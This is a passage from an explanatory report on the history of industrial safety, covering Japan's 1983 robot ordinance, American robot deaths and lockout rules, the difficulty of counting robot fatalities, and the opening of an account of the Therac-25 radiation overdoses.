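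A comparison with Sweden suggested that the risk was not trivial. A Swedish metalworkers' union had recorded 15 accidents in 30 months among about 270 robots, which the Swedish researchers considered low. Kawaguchi and colleagues calculated that this was one accident a year for every 45 robots, slightly worse than the rate for power presses in Japan, the machines with the most accidents. They admitted that conditions in the two countries differed, and 15 accidents is a small number to base a rate on.

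International bodies did not settle whether people or machines were mostly to blame. In a 1985 Reuters report, which the Los Angeles Times printed as *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns*, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, cited a 1981 death in Japan in which a robot crushed a mechanic against a processing machine. The mechanic was almost certainly Urada. The ILO said most robot mishaps resulted from human error and that workers could avoid them by being more aware of the risks.

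The same organisation later published nearly the opposite view. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Safety Principles for Industrial Robots* (2011), an online version of a 1990s article, cites investigations in Japan that attributed more than half of robot accidents to faults in the electronic control circuits and less than 20% to human error. It concludes that training people to behave differently cannot prevent accidents caused by faulty circuits.

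Some of the disagreement probably comes from how investigators classify cases. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots*, a Labour Ministry official in 1987 counted ten robot deaths in nine years and said that six of the victims died when robots made "unexpected movements". That phrase could cover both the official's example of a robot that turned left instead of right, which sounds like a malfunction, and a robot that resumes its program as designed but surprises the person standing in front of it. Urada's death, as Fujimori describes it, involved no circuit fault, but "human error" doesn't describe it well either if nothing warned him that the arm was about to move.

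### What the 1983 ordinance required

Japan already had a general rule that covered much of what Urada was doing. Article 107 of its safety ordinance required employers to stop a machine before anyone cleaned, inspected or repaired it, and to prevent other people from restarting it. Fujimori writes that inspectors often find firms breaking this rule, either by leaving the machine running or by stopping it but doing nothing to keep it off.

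The ministry decided that general rules were not enough for robots, because their movements were hard to predict and some work on them had to be done with the power on. It issued an amendment on June 20, 1983, most of which took effect on July 1. The table draws on Fujimori's account and the article-by-article summary in *Labor Law*.

| Provision | When it applies | What the employer must do |
|---|---|---|
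| Article 150-3 | Programming a robot, or checking its program, inside the work envelope | Set rules on procedure, speed, signals between workers, emergencies and restarting; make sure the worker or a supervisor can stop the robot; keep others off the controls |
| Article 150-4 | A robot is running and contact could endanger workers | Put up a fence or enclosure, or take other measures that prevent the danger |
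| Article 150-5 | Inspection, repair, adjustment or cleaning | Stop the robot and keep others from starting it, for example with a locked switch or a notice; if it must run, take precautions similar to those for programming |
| Article 151 | Before programming begins | Check the cable coverings, the arm's movement, the brake and the emergency stop, and repair any faults |
| Article 36 | Workers who program or inspect robots inside the envelope | Give them special training, both in the classroom and hands-on |

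A ministry circular of June 28, 1983, which explained how to apply the ordinance, allowed employers to meet the fence rule in other ways. They could install light beams or pressure-sensitive mats that detected a person, or post a guard to keep people out. They could also use a rope or chain, provided they put up a "no entry" sign and made sure that workers knew about it. A rope and a sign depend entirely on workers obeying them, an approach that Kawaguchi and colleagues had criticised six months earlier. If Urada did jump over a low barrier, an employer could have put up something similar after 1983 and still complied with the rule.

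It is also unclear whether the repair rule would have saved him. Fujimori treats article 150-5 as the robot version of article 107, and its locks and notices protect a worker from somebody else starting the robot. The worker in case 3 restarted the robot himself after finishing the repair. Preventing his death would have taken a firm rule about standing clear before reconnecting the robot, a switch outside its reach, or a sensor that kept it from moving while someone was there. The required training might have helped by teaching him that a robot waiting for a signal may move as soon as it gets one.

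According to a 2018 summary of the regulations by the Japan Robot Association, the ordinance does not apply to a robot whose motors are rated at 80 watts or less, or to a machine with a fixed program that only repeats one simple movement. Robots still under research and development are also outside the definition, and the head of the ministry's labour standards bureau can exempt others that seem harmless. Fujimori explains that a small machine is unlikely to injure anyone, and that people can easily predict a simple repeated movement.

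The 80-watt limit is a rough measure of danger. Mechanical power is force multiplied by speed, so an 80-watt motor with suitable gears could, ignoring friction, push with 800 newtons at 10 centimetres per second. That force is about the weight of an 80-kilogram person and could easily trap someone. The limit also applies to the largest motor rather than to the total, so a robot with six 80-watt motors would be exempt. Still, low-powered robots probably were much safer than the hydraulic machines of the time. The limit was also easy to check, which mattered because breaking some of the safety rules was a criminal offence and firms needed to know whether the rules applied to them.

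### Why the duties fell on employers

All of these binding duties fell on the employer. Robots still did not need the approval required for boilers and cranes, nor did they have to meet the structural standards or pass the official examinations that Japanese law imposes on some other machines. On September 1, 1983, the ministry published guidelines on choosing, installing, using and inspecting robots, and on training. They gave more practical detail than the ordinance could, but they were advice on how employers could meet their duties and did not require manufacturers to get their designs approved.

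The ministry also decided not to require an operations chief, a qualified person who directs a dangerous job on site, though Japanese law requires one for some other kinds of work. Fujimori explains that robots varied too much and that the people around them mostly patrolled while the robots did the work. Instead, employers had to write procedures suited to their own robots. This was sensible because factories used robots so differently, but the quality of protection then depended on how well each employer understood the hazards.

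In Michigan, the workers' compensation system protected Ford from a lawsuit, so the family sued the manufacturer instead. Japan's ordinance placed all its binding duties on the employer rather than the manufacturer. The Michigan system compensated a family after a death, while the ordinance was meant to prevent the next one. Even so, people who knew only the Michigan verdict would probably hold the manufacturer responsible for a robot death, while those who knew only the Japanese rules would probably hold the employer responsible. Kawasaki was both, and the new rules applied to how it ran its own factory but hardly affected the robots it sold.

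The ministry's 2001 machine safety guidelines, revised in 2007, asked more of manufacturers but still did not compel them. The guidelines call on the maker to assess a machine's risks, reduce them through design, and tell the buyer about any that remain. The employer then uses this information to make a second assessment. In *Proposal of Revision of Regulations Based on Labour Accident Analysis*, Hoshi, Ikeda and colleagues (2012) were still recommending that the regulations require manufacturers, or the firms that assemble robots into production lines, to supply this information. They found that most accidents happened when people entered a robot's working area for maintenance or inspection, as Urada had done three decades earlier.

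### Did Urada's death lead to the ordinance?

Fujimori makes the strongest case that the death led to Japan's robot rules. He starts with the death, notes that Japan had no robot rules until then, and goes on to the survey and the amendment. The timing also fits, since the ministry began its survey a year after the accident and issued the ordinance eleven months later. Specialists still refer to the "Urada case", which suggests that they see it as a turning point.

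But Fujimori was writing long afterwards and quotes no ministry document from the time that gives the death as the reason. Nakayama, Matsuo and Saito, who reviewed the ordinance in *Labor Law* soon after it passed, do not mention Urada. They attributed the ordinance to the growing number of accidents as robots spread, and wrote that the government had acted "belatedly". This suggests that the wider pattern of accidents had already made the need for rules clear. The three also wanted the government to go further, by requiring employers to halt normal operation during programming and inspection, except for trial runs, and by covering robots still under development.

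Robots were spreading quickly. Kawasaki Robotics says in its company history that it took nine years to sell its first 500 Unimate robots but only two to sell the next 500, reaching 1,000 by May 1980. Given this growth, the ministry would probably have written robot rules in the 1980s even if Urada had lived.

The ordinance also covers much more than Urada's accident. Much of it concerns programming, which he does not seem to have been doing, and the part closest to his case largely repeats article 107. In the technical note, completed in October 1982, the ministry's own institute argued for new safety measures on the basis of many accidents and near-misses, without singling out any one death.

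Most likely, Urada's death drew the ministry's attention to a problem that was already growing and made it act sooner, and the survey and the engineers' research shaped what the rules said. It is fair to say that the death led to the rules if that means it was one of the prompts. There is little evidence that Japan would have left robots unregulated otherwise.

### Working beside robots after 2013

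For the next thirty years, many firms treated article 150-4 as an order to fence in every robot above 80 watts. Kawasaki Robotics told customers in its *Kawasaki Robot e-News* (2013), published from Akashi, where Urada died, that such robots "must be enclosed by a fence". The ordinance requires a fence or other measures only where contact could endanger a worker. But cautious employers had no official guidance on when a powerful robot would be safe enough to leave unfenced, and in 1983 almost none would have been.

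By the 2010s, manufacturers were designing robots to work next to people, and the international standard for industrial robots allowed it. The ministry asked its safety institute to study whether Japan should allow it too. *Global harmonization of safety regulations for the use of industrial robots* (Saito, Hoshi and colleagues, 2015) reported that a survey of robot makers and users found potential demand for people and robots to work together, but that firms had difficulty assessing the risks. In 2013 a regulatory reform office in the Cabinet Office recommended to Prime Minister Shinzo Abe that Japan allow such work without changing the text of the ordinance. Kawasaki welcomed the proposal in its newsletter as a way to make factories more efficient.

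The ministry made the change by revising its circular on December 24, 2013. Fujimori describes two ways for an employer to show that a robot does not need a fence. One is to assess the risks, reduce them, and conclude that contact with the robot would no longer endanger anyone. A leaflet from the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, the labour ministry's successor, tells employers to keep a record of the result. The other is to use a robot whose makers and installers followed the 2011 editions of the international standard, ISO 10218, and to operate it under the conditions they intended.

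A risk assessment has to consider how hard the arm can hit, whether it has sharp or protruding parts, and whether it could trap a person against something. For trapping, the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *産業用ロボットに係る労働安全衛生規則第150条の４の施行通達の一部改正に当たっての留意事項について* (2013), a notice to local labour bureaus, gives two options. Either the arm should never come within 500 millimetres of surrounding structures, or a trapped person should be able to get free by hand with the robot's power off. These measures address accidents like Urada's far more directly than a rope and a sign would. For force, the notice refers to international limits that experts were still negotiating, so the ministry allowed people to work alongside robots before there was an agreed figure for how hard a robot could safely hit someone.

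The revision moved towards what Kawaguchi and colleagues had wanted in 1982, because a firm could now satisfy the rule by making the robot less dangerous. But it let the employer decide whether to do without a fence, which saves floor space and money. Saito and colleagues had found that firms struggled with this kind of assessment. A careful employer can probably do it well with the manufacturer's help, but others may write down the conclusion they want, and an inspector might not look at the document until after an accident.

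Japan's circular relies on the 2011 edition of the standard, but a new edition came out in 2025. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. Unless the ministry updates the circular, a firm that buys a robot built only to the new edition may have to rely on its own risk assessment.

Parliament amended the safety law underlying the ordinance in 2025. From April 2027, self-employed people will also have to take safety training before doing dangerous work, according to a labour ministry leaflet. Programming and inspecting robots count as dangerous work under article 36, so the change should cover independent robot technicians, who often do the jobs that bring people closest to the arm.

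Deaths like Urada's still happen. In June 2025 a temporary agency worker operating welding robots at a transport equipment factory in Shizuoka prefecture leaned between a transfer robot and a parts fixture to check the equipment. The robot pinned the worker against the fixture. The worker never regained consciousness and died on January 7, 2026, according to the Shizuoka Labour Bureau's *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)* (2026), a monthly list of workplace deaths. In its brief entry, the bureau does not assign blame or record whether the robot had a fence.

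## Public-health investigations and counts of robot deaths in factories

The Shizuoka bureau described its robot death in a few lines. Researchers at NIOSH, the American research institute, published five accounts of the Michigan die-casting death between 1984 and 1990, with varying emphasis on the worker, the workplace layout and the supervisors. The institute, which could not fine anyone or award damages, wanted to learn what makes such deaths likely. That requires comparing many cases, and in 1984 it had very few.

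### The die-casting death of July 1984

The company had about 280 employees and 24 die-casting machines, which make parts by forcing molten metal into a mould. It ran three shifts, and employees had recently been working six and sometimes seven days a week. Robots served two of the machines. The robot in this accident was a hydraulic Unimate, the American make that Kawasaki built under licence. According to *Working with robots* (Etherton and Collins, 1990), the company had bought it second-hand and designed the layout and safeguards itself, without the manufacturer's help.

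The operator was 34 and had worked in die casting for 15 years. Three weeks before the accident, he had finished the manufacturer's one-week robot course. His colleagues considered him one of the most skilled people on the new system, and he had nicknamed the robot "Robby".

About once a minute, the robot took a casting out of the die-casting machine, dipped it in a cooling tank and put it into a press that trimmed off the excess metal. A waist-high rail with an interlocked gate ran along two sides of the area the robot could reach. But the rail left a 32-inch gap between the gate and the die-casting machine, and a 19-inch gap between its other end and the press, so a person could walk in without touching the gate. Inside this area, the company had installed a steel post four inches thick, called the "safety pole", to keep the robot's arm from swinging into the aisle if the robot went out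 of control.

At about 1 p.m. on Saturday, July 21, the operator went in while the robot was running. The back end of the robot swung round and pinned him against the pole. An air gun lay beside him afterwards, so he may have been clearing scrap metal off the floor. *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, a 1985 notice from CDC, NIOSH's parent agency, adds that another employee usually did this job, with the robot on hold.

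The robot stalled but kept pressing on the operator's chest because its program was still driving it to finish the movement. A man at the next machine heard the air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes before he went to look. Workers tried several times to move the robot with its teach pendant, the hand-held box used to program it, but failed. The director of manufacturing finally freed the operator with a second pendant fetched from another robot. By then he had been trapped for about half an hour, according to Etherton and Collins. His heart had stopped, and he died of brain damage five days later.

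X-rays showed no injury to his bones or organs, and the coroner saw no outward signs of crushing. This suggests that sustained pressure killed him, not the initial blow. A robot that backed away from obstacles might only have bruised him, and Sanderson and colleagues noted that one American manufacturer had already developed a system that made robots do this. Faster rescue might also have saved him, but his coworkers, like Urada's, had trouble freeing him from the robot.

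### Was the victim's behaviour the major factor?

NIOSH's original report tentatively named the victim's behaviour as the major factor, and there is a reasonable case for this. He had ignored both the warning in his training and warnings from fellow workers who had seen him go in before. He could have put the robot on hold first, which would almost certainly have saved his life.

But the same could be said of the gaps and the pole. The interlocked gate was supposed to ensure that nobody could reach the robot without stopping it, but the gaps let people in while it was running. The robot then pinned him against the pole. He knew that he was breaking a rule, but Sanderson and colleagues acknowledged that neither he nor the managers had recognised this danger. A general course from the robot's manufacturer is unlikely to have covered a pole that the customer had added.

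NIOSH's advice also suggests that the layout contributed to the death. In its December 1984 alert, NIOSH called the death "preventable" and made seven recommendations about design, three about training and two about supervision. The company closed the gaps with a six-foot fence and removed the pole. The CDC notice lists the operator's probable overconfidence as only one of three possible factors. The others are a rail that could not keep out someone determined to enter and a hazard that nobody had noticed.

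OSHA goes further in its current technical manual for inspectors, which describes what is clearly the same accident and lists two possible causes, inadequate guarding and a badly placed pole, without mentioning the victim's behaviour. Its earlier manual said only that an operator had entered the envelope and the robot had pinned him, which leaves readers to decide who was to blame. OSHA can cite employers but not workers, so it has good reason to concentrate on what an employer could have changed.

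The way NIOSH investigated may have made the victim's conduct stand out. Its team interviewed managers, colleagues, the local union president and the rescuers, but could not interview the victim, the only person who could have explained why he went in. Witnesses are more likely to mention a warning that somebody ignored than a post that everyone had taken for a safety device. State inspectors had already investigated, but NIOSH's accounts do not give their findings.

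A second death makes the layout look more important. On October 11, 1986, a robot killed a 51-year-old man at a car-parts plant. The robot was carrying starter-motor housings between conveyors and milling machines when its arm hit him in the chest, knocked him onto a conveyor and held him there. He had worked with the system for nine years, whereas the die-casting operator had just finished his training. Both plants had openings without interlocks next to the interlocked gate.

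Ten months earlier, the same robot had hit the same man on the back of the head. His employer added a folding gate, with an interlock on only half of it, and told him again to stop the robot before going in. This history could support blaming his behaviour, since he had every reason to know the danger, but it is also evidence that telling people to stay out does not work very well. After he died, the plant closed the openings and programmed the robot to cut its own power if a movement took too long. The power cutoff would limit the kind of prolonged pressure that killed the die-casting operator.

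Etherton and Collins mainly recommended that supervisors enforce the rules more strictly and watch for gaps in the guarding. That seems sensible, but it moves the responsibility to another group of employees who may have had little say over how the company installed its robots.

A single death cannot show which cause matters most. To say that workers' behaviour mattered more than layout, researchers would need to know how often workers entered other robots' working areas without being hurt, and whether better-guarded plants had fewer deaths. Without those data, calling a cause a "major factor" is an opinion about which of several necessary conditions deserves the most attention.

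### Early accident counts

Sanderson and colleagues compared the Michigan death with the four Japanese deaths on their list. They wrote that all five victims were experienced, had gone in to fix a perceived problem and had bypassed a safety measure. In each case the robot struck the worker from behind and pushed him against other equipment. They thought this pattern might predict future deaths. The 1986 death fits most of the pattern, although the robot hit that man from the front and nobody knows why he had gone in. The pattern could partly reflect which accidents attract a detailed report, since these were only the published cases.

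NIOSH emphasised unauthorised entry in Michigan, but according to the CDC notice, it accounted for only 11.2% of robot injuries in a Japanese survey and 5.1% in a Swedish one. In both surveys, the largest share of injuries happened while someone was programming or repairing the robot.

But the percentages rest on very few cases. The Japanese figure comes from a 1977 paper by Sugimoto, who also co-wrote the 1982 technical note with Kawaguchi. Two of the 18 near-misses in that note, or 11.1%, involved somebody carelessly approaching a robot. So the 11.2% of "injuries" is probably two incidents, in which perhaps nobody was injured. Sanderson and colleagues, however, cite the 1977 paper for 18 accidents that did cause injury, and call unauthorised entry an important factor in them. The near-misses seem to have been recorded as injuries somewhere between the Japanese research and NIOSH's account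 of it.

Sweden had better data. In a series of 36 accidents, 15 happened during repair, programming or setting up, and 14 during normal operation, although robots spend most of their time in normal operation. If repair, programming and setting up took a tenth of a robot's time, accidents would have been almost ten times as frequent per hour of that work as per hour of normal operation. The one-tenth is only an illustration, since the series does not include working hours. In 1977 Sweden had one accident for every 40 robots, close to the rate of one for every 45 that Kawaguchi and colleagues calculated from Swedish union figures. The two rates may be based partly on the same accidents.

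Such rates also depend on what counts as a robot. The CDC notice put the number of robots in American workplaces in 1982 at 6,200, or 22% of the world total. That implies about 28,000 worldwide and at most 22,000 in Japan. Kawaguchi and colleagues, writing in the same year, put Japan's total at more than 90,000. For the same number of accidents, Japan's accident rate would be at least four times as high under the narrower definition as under the broader one.

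### Modern counts and their definitions

The US national census of fatal work injuries, which draws on death certificates, news reports and government files, has had no separate code for robots for most of its history. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, therefore searched the census's short written descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. Layne found 41 deaths. In at least 32, a robot moving under its own power had struck or otherwise touched the victim. The definition was broad enough to include a worker who fell from a height while repairing a robot.

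NIOSH had earlier reported 61 robot deaths for 1992 to 2015, according to Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways*. That is 20 more than Layne's count, which also came from NIOSH and covered two more years. The magazine does not explain how NIOSH reached the earlier total. Layne excluded cases in which the description mentioned a robot only as part of the victim's usual job, and stricter checking of this kind may account for much of the difference.

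Other researchers have used records that cover different accidents. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) reports a search for "robot" in OSHA's online accident records, which go back to 1984. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders and colleagues used the severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA after events such as amputations. They called for safety systems that can detect a single hand or finger, not just a whole person. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) examines insurance claims, most of them for minor injuries. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* covers reported injuries in South Korea.

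| Source | Place and period | What it counted | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | United States, 1992–2017 | Deaths | 41 | 1.6 |
| Business Insurance, citing NIOSH | United States, 1992–2015 | Deaths | 61 | 2.5 |
| *Robot Accident Investigation* | United States, from 1984 | Accidents in OSHA's online records | 43, of which 29 fatal | About 1 |
| *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* | United States, 2015–2022 | Accidents in severe injury reports | 77 | 10 |
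| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio, 2001–2020 | Compensation claims | 1,076 | 54 |
| *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* | South Korea, 2009–2019 | Reported injury accidents | 369 | 34 |

Ohio appears to have more robot injuries than all of South Korea, but it is very unlikely that more dangerous robots explain the difference. About 85% of the Ohio claims covered only medical care or involved no more than a week off work, and many such injuries would probably never reach an official accident register. Two thirds of the robot accidents in OSHA's online records were fatal, which overstates how often robot accidents kill someone because the agency mostly investigates deaths and serious injuries.

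A fifth of the Ohio claims involved overexertion, such as a worker straining their back while lifting robot parts. Such an injury is "robot-related" because a robot was part of the job, but no fence or sensor would have prevented it. Suresh and colleagues also classed three quarters of the claims as involving robot arms in "collaborative applications". That label described how the robot was being used, and covered common tasks such as welding, assembly and moving materials, so the figure does not mean that the new robots designed to work beside people caused most of the injuries.

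Keyword searches pick up many irrelevant cases and miss some relevant ones. In Ohio, three reviewers read 2,399 possible claims and rejected more than half. Layne thought the search for deaths had probably missed some, because it left out words like "manipulator" and some descriptions had little detail. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots* mentions that investigators in Washington State also rely on keywords, and argues that a standard classification would help. By 2023 the federal statistics bureau was considering a code for robots.

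These problems make it hard to tell whether robots are becoming safer. Layne found 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, while the number of industrial robots installed worldwide each year rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. This suggests that deaths per robot fell sharply, though the worldwide figure is a poor measure of the number of robots in American factories. The fall may be even larger, because the descriptions became longer from 2011, which made robots easier to find in the later cases. In Ohio, yearly claims fell by 51% over two decades, and those with more than a week off work fell by 61%. Safer robots could explain this, but so could fewer factory jobs or a change in how readily workers claim.

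### What the counts leave out about fault

At least 24 of the 41 deaths Layne counted happened during maintenance. Where the records described the work, it was mostly clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. Safety engineers can use this to decide where to concentrate, but it doesn't show who was at fault, because the worker may have ignored a good lockout procedure or the employer may never have written one.

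Some official counts assign causes to deaths, and the rules for coding those causes can result in blame that nobody decided to assign. OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), the agency's published reasons for its lockout rule, describes a study of 83 deaths between 1974 and 1980. The analysts attributed 21 to failure to switch the machine off and only seven to equipment failure. Accidental activation and "lack of adherence to safe work practices" together accounted for 50.

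If a worker died in a running machine, the analysts recorded a failure to switch it off unless the file said otherwise. They did not add missing procedures or poor training as causes. If investigators found the machine running, the analysts assumed that the victim had left it on, not that a colleague had restarted it. The category for unsafe practices also combined workers who broke a procedure with workers whose employer had none, although the two cases differ in who was at fault.

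Under these rules, Williams and the die-casting operator would probably both have been counted as men who failed to switch off a machine. The totals would not have shown the missing warning on Litton's carts or the pole in Michigan. The analysts were trying not to infer more than a file recorded, but when a file has little detail, that approach usually puts the blame on the victim.

In another survey that OSHA used, 653 of 833 workers hurt in 1980 while cleaning, repairing or unjamming equipment said that it had been on. They could give more than one reason for this: 209 hadn't thought it necessary to turn the equipment off, 209 said the task could not be done with the power off, 112 thought that switching off would slow production or take too long, and 69 said that company procedure did not require it. Of the 554 who answered a question about training, 340 had received no instruction in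 lockout. Injured workers may present themselves in a good light, but their answers include pressures and gaps in training that cannot be seen in the coded deaths. Neither study was specifically about robots.

### Which deaths led to American rules?

NIOSH's December 1984 alert has the clearest connection to a particular death. It described the die-casting accident, which NIOSH then believed was the country's first robot death. It also asked companies, designers and inspectors to adopt its recommendations, which were not legally binding.

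The first American robot safety standard, R15.06, is less closely connected to the 1984 death, which may have strengthened the case for it but did not prompt the work on it. The Robotic Industries Association, an industry group, developed the standard, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which oversees voluntary standards, published it in 1986. Suresh and colleagues trace it to 1982, two years before the accident. Sanderson and colleagues quote a 1984 draft that already said chains, ropes and rails only warn people, and that a more dangerous robot may need a six-foot fence.

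The published standard, which was voluntary, required a barrier that kept people out "except by opening an interlocked gate". Neither the Michigan rail, which had two gaps, nor the barrier at the plant where the second man died in October 1986 would have met this requirement. OSHA's 1987 guidelines gave very similar advice about gates and also did not bind employers. *Survey of robot safety in industry* covered 19 companies with a total of more than 580 robots. Only a fifth of the robots were fully enclosed, and 60% had a limited barrier or none. The survey found that companies conformed poorly to both OSHA's rules and the industry standard.

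The 1989 lockout rule was binding, and it is the rule most likely to have resulted from Williams's death. On May 17, 1979, less than four months after he died, the United Auto Workers (UAW), which represented Ford's factory workers, petitioned OSHA for an emergency rule on locking out machines. The union attached summaries of 22 members' deaths since 1974 that it attributed to lockout failures.

Williams may well have been one of the 22. But in its published reasons for the rule, OSHA did not name him when it described the petition or the rule's history. In the seven "typical" accidents it described, the victims were working on a granite saw, a flour mixer and other ordinary machines, not robots. OSHA had also been gathering information for such a rule since 1977. If Williams's death contributed to the rule at all, it was probably as one case among many.

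The rest of the history supports this, since a rule that took a decade and a lawsuit is unlikely to owe much to a single accident. OSHA refused the emergency rule in September 1979 and invited public comment in 1980. It took most of its proposal from a general lockout standard that ANSI published in 1982, and did not issue the final rule until September 1, 1989. OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy; Lockout/Tagout; Suspension of Effective Date* (1989) gave employers until January 2, 1990 to comply. The union then sued, and a federal appeals court sent the rule back to OSHA for better reasons on three points. OSHA supplied them in *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout); Supplemental Statement of Reasons* (1993).

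The rule requires employers to lock out equipment during servicing if it can be locked, unless they can show that a warning tag would fully protect workers. They must also write procedures and train workers. Before the rule, OSHA often had to rely on employers' general duty to keep workplaces safe, and to prove in each contested case that the hazard was "recognized". That would have been difficult with a danger like the pole, which nobody at the plant had recognized.

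Whether the rule would have covered Williams depends partly on why he was in the racks. OSHA required lockout for servicing and relied on machine guards to protect people during ordinary production. Investigating a malfunction counts as servicing, but fetching parts by hand because the system was slow could arguably count as production work, even though it would still have put him in the path of the carts. Either way, the duty would have been Ford's, so a federal inspector could have examined the conduct that the Michigan courts never had to judge.

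The rule probably saved lives. Relias Media's *Lockout/tagout standard successful in saving lives* reports that lockout-related deaths in the union's own data fell by 20% a year between 1989 and 1997, or more than 80% over the eight years. Steelworkers' records showed a 55% reduction over seven years. The unions had campaigned for such a rule, and neither figure has a comparison group, but chance and general improvements in safety probably don't fully explain falls this large. Wanda Holbrook's death in 2015 and Layne's maintenance cases show that lockout has not solved the problem for robots.

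### The 2025 standards and the European regulation

R15.06 has changed a good deal since 1986. Suresh and colleagues note that the 1999 edition introduced a structured way of assessing hazards, and that the 2012 edition aligned the American standard with the international standard, ISO 10218. New editions of both standards came out in 2025, but OSHA's manual still refers inspectors to the 2012 edition of R15.06. The manual also describes an approach that relies first on the robot's manufacturer and installer to reduce risk, and only then on the employer. But the manufacturer's part is largely voluntary. OSHA suggests that employers write compliance with the standard into their contracts with installers.

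The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires manufacturers to make sure that a machine meets safety requirements before they sell it. The die-casting company would be a harder case for any system that relies on manufacturers, because it bought a used robot and designed its own guarding, and the manufacturer had not put up the rail or the pole.

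## Engineering reconstruction: the Therac-25 radiation overdoses

The hospitals that bought the Therac-25 had much less control over its safeguards than the die-casting company had over those on its robot. AECL designed the machine, wrote its software and chose which safety devices to leave out, and hospital staff could not examine the program. When patients developed burns, the hospitals had to ask AECL whether the machine could have caused them. Until April 1986, AECL usually said it could not have.

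### Two beams and a turntable

The Therac-25 treated shallow tumours with a beam of accelerated electrons. For deeper tumours, it fired the electrons at a target to produce X-rays.

In electron mode, magnets spread a weak beam over the treatment area. In X-ray mode, a cone-shaped filter evened out the X-rays but absorbed most of them, so the electron beam had to be about 100 times stronger. That beam was extremely dangerous unless the target and the filter were in its path.

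A turntable moved the right equipment into place. It had one position for electrons, one for X-rays and a third, the "field-light" position, in which a mirror and an ordinary light showed staff where the beam would land. The beam was never supposed to come on in this position. Three small switches signalled the turntable's position to the computer.

AECL had developed two earlier models, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20, with the French company CGR. Both were existing accelerators with a computer added for convenience, and could work without it. AECL designed the Therac-25 around the computer and decided not to duplicate all the older hardware protection. Leveson and Turner suggest that companies made this choice because they thought hardware backups were not worth the expense, or because they trusted software more.

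One person wrote the software over several years, reusing parts of the earlier machines' programs. When AECL analysed the Therac-25's safety in 1983, it assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the calculation. In its fault tree, AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, but did not justify the figure.

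The operator typed in the prescription from outside the shielded treatment room. Some malfunctions required a full reset, but many others only paused the machine, and the operator could press "P" to proceed. Error messages were often just the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not explain them. A therapist at one clinic reported about 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that her training had mentioned "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

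### The first three overdoses

Katie Yarborough, a 61-year-old manicurist, was having electron treatment at a clinic in Marietta, Georgia, after breast cancer surgery. On June 3, 1985, she felt intense heat when the beam came on and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician said that was not possible. There is no record of the treatment data because the machine's printout feature was off.

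Tim Still, the clinic's physicist, phoned AECL to ask whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later, AECL's engineers said no. About two weeks after the treatment, Still saw a red mark on the patient's back that matched the one on her chest, as if a beam had gone through her. He later estimated that she had received 15,000 to 20,000 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), when a typical treatment was about 200. Rose reported in *Fatal Dose* (1994), a Canadian magazine article, that Still told other physicists about the injury. By his account, AECL then phoned him and said this was libel unless he had proof.

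The second overdose came seven weeks later in Hamilton, Ontario. The operator's screen showed "no dose" and an error called "H-tilt" each time the machine paused. A hospital technician found nothing wrong with the machine. The patient felt burning during the treatment and came back three days later with pain and swelling in her hip. The clinic then took the machine out of service and told AECL.

This time AECL accepted that the machine might be at fault. Its engineers could not reproduce the problem, but they suspected that one of the turntable's switches had briefly failed. They changed the system so that it could tolerate one bad switch and added a software check on the turntable's movement. In September 1985 AECL told hospitals that these changes had improved safety by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000.

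AECL had no basis for this figure because it did not know what had caused the overdose. It told the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that it "cannot be firm on the exact cause". Leveson and Turner guess that AECL multiplied the chance of a switch failing, typically about one in 100,000, by the chance of the other interlocks failing.

That would make sense only if a bad switch were the main way to overdose a patient. In an invented example, bad switches cause one overdose per million treatments and software faults cause nine. Making the switch problem 100,000 times rarer would reduce the total from ten to about nine, or by only 10%. AECL's earlier safety analysis had left out software errors, so a calculation built on it would not have counted the nine overdoses caused by software.

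The figure caused harm at a hospital in Yakima, Washington. In December 1985 a woman there developed red stripes on her hip after a treatment. Leveson and Turner do not describe what the operator saw. The staff kept treating her until January 6 because they had not recognised the reaction as abnormal. They then suspected the slotted trays that held blocks in the beam's path, but somebody had already thrown them away. They also learned that she slept with a heating pad, but when they X-rayed it, its wires did not match the stripes.

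The hospital wrote to AECL on January 31, 1986. On February 24 AECL replied that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused the injury, and gave two pages of technical reasons. It added that there had "apparently been no other instances of similar damage". But AECL knew about the Hamilton patient, and Yarborough had sued it the previous autumn. (AECL later said that it first received her lawsuit in March 1986, while Still said that it received official notice in November 1985.)

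The Yakima staff recorded the cause as unknown. Their physicist later explained that they had not suspected an overdose because AECL had promised such a large improvement in safety. Leveson adds that AECL also used the figure as evidence that its machine could not have burned the woman. The figure came from a calculation that ignored software, but it became a reason not to investigate the software.

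### The editing fault at Tyler

On March 21, 1986, Ray Cox, an oilfield worker, came to the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler for electron treatment on his back. The operator typed "x" for X-ray by mistake, then moved the cursor up and changed it to "e" for electron. The screen showed that the settings were verified and the beam was ready. She turned the beam on, and the machine paused and displayed the message "Malfunction 54".

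The display showed that Cox had received only 6 of the 202 units of radiation the operator had requested, so she pressed "P" to proceed. But Cox had already felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when the second exposure hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

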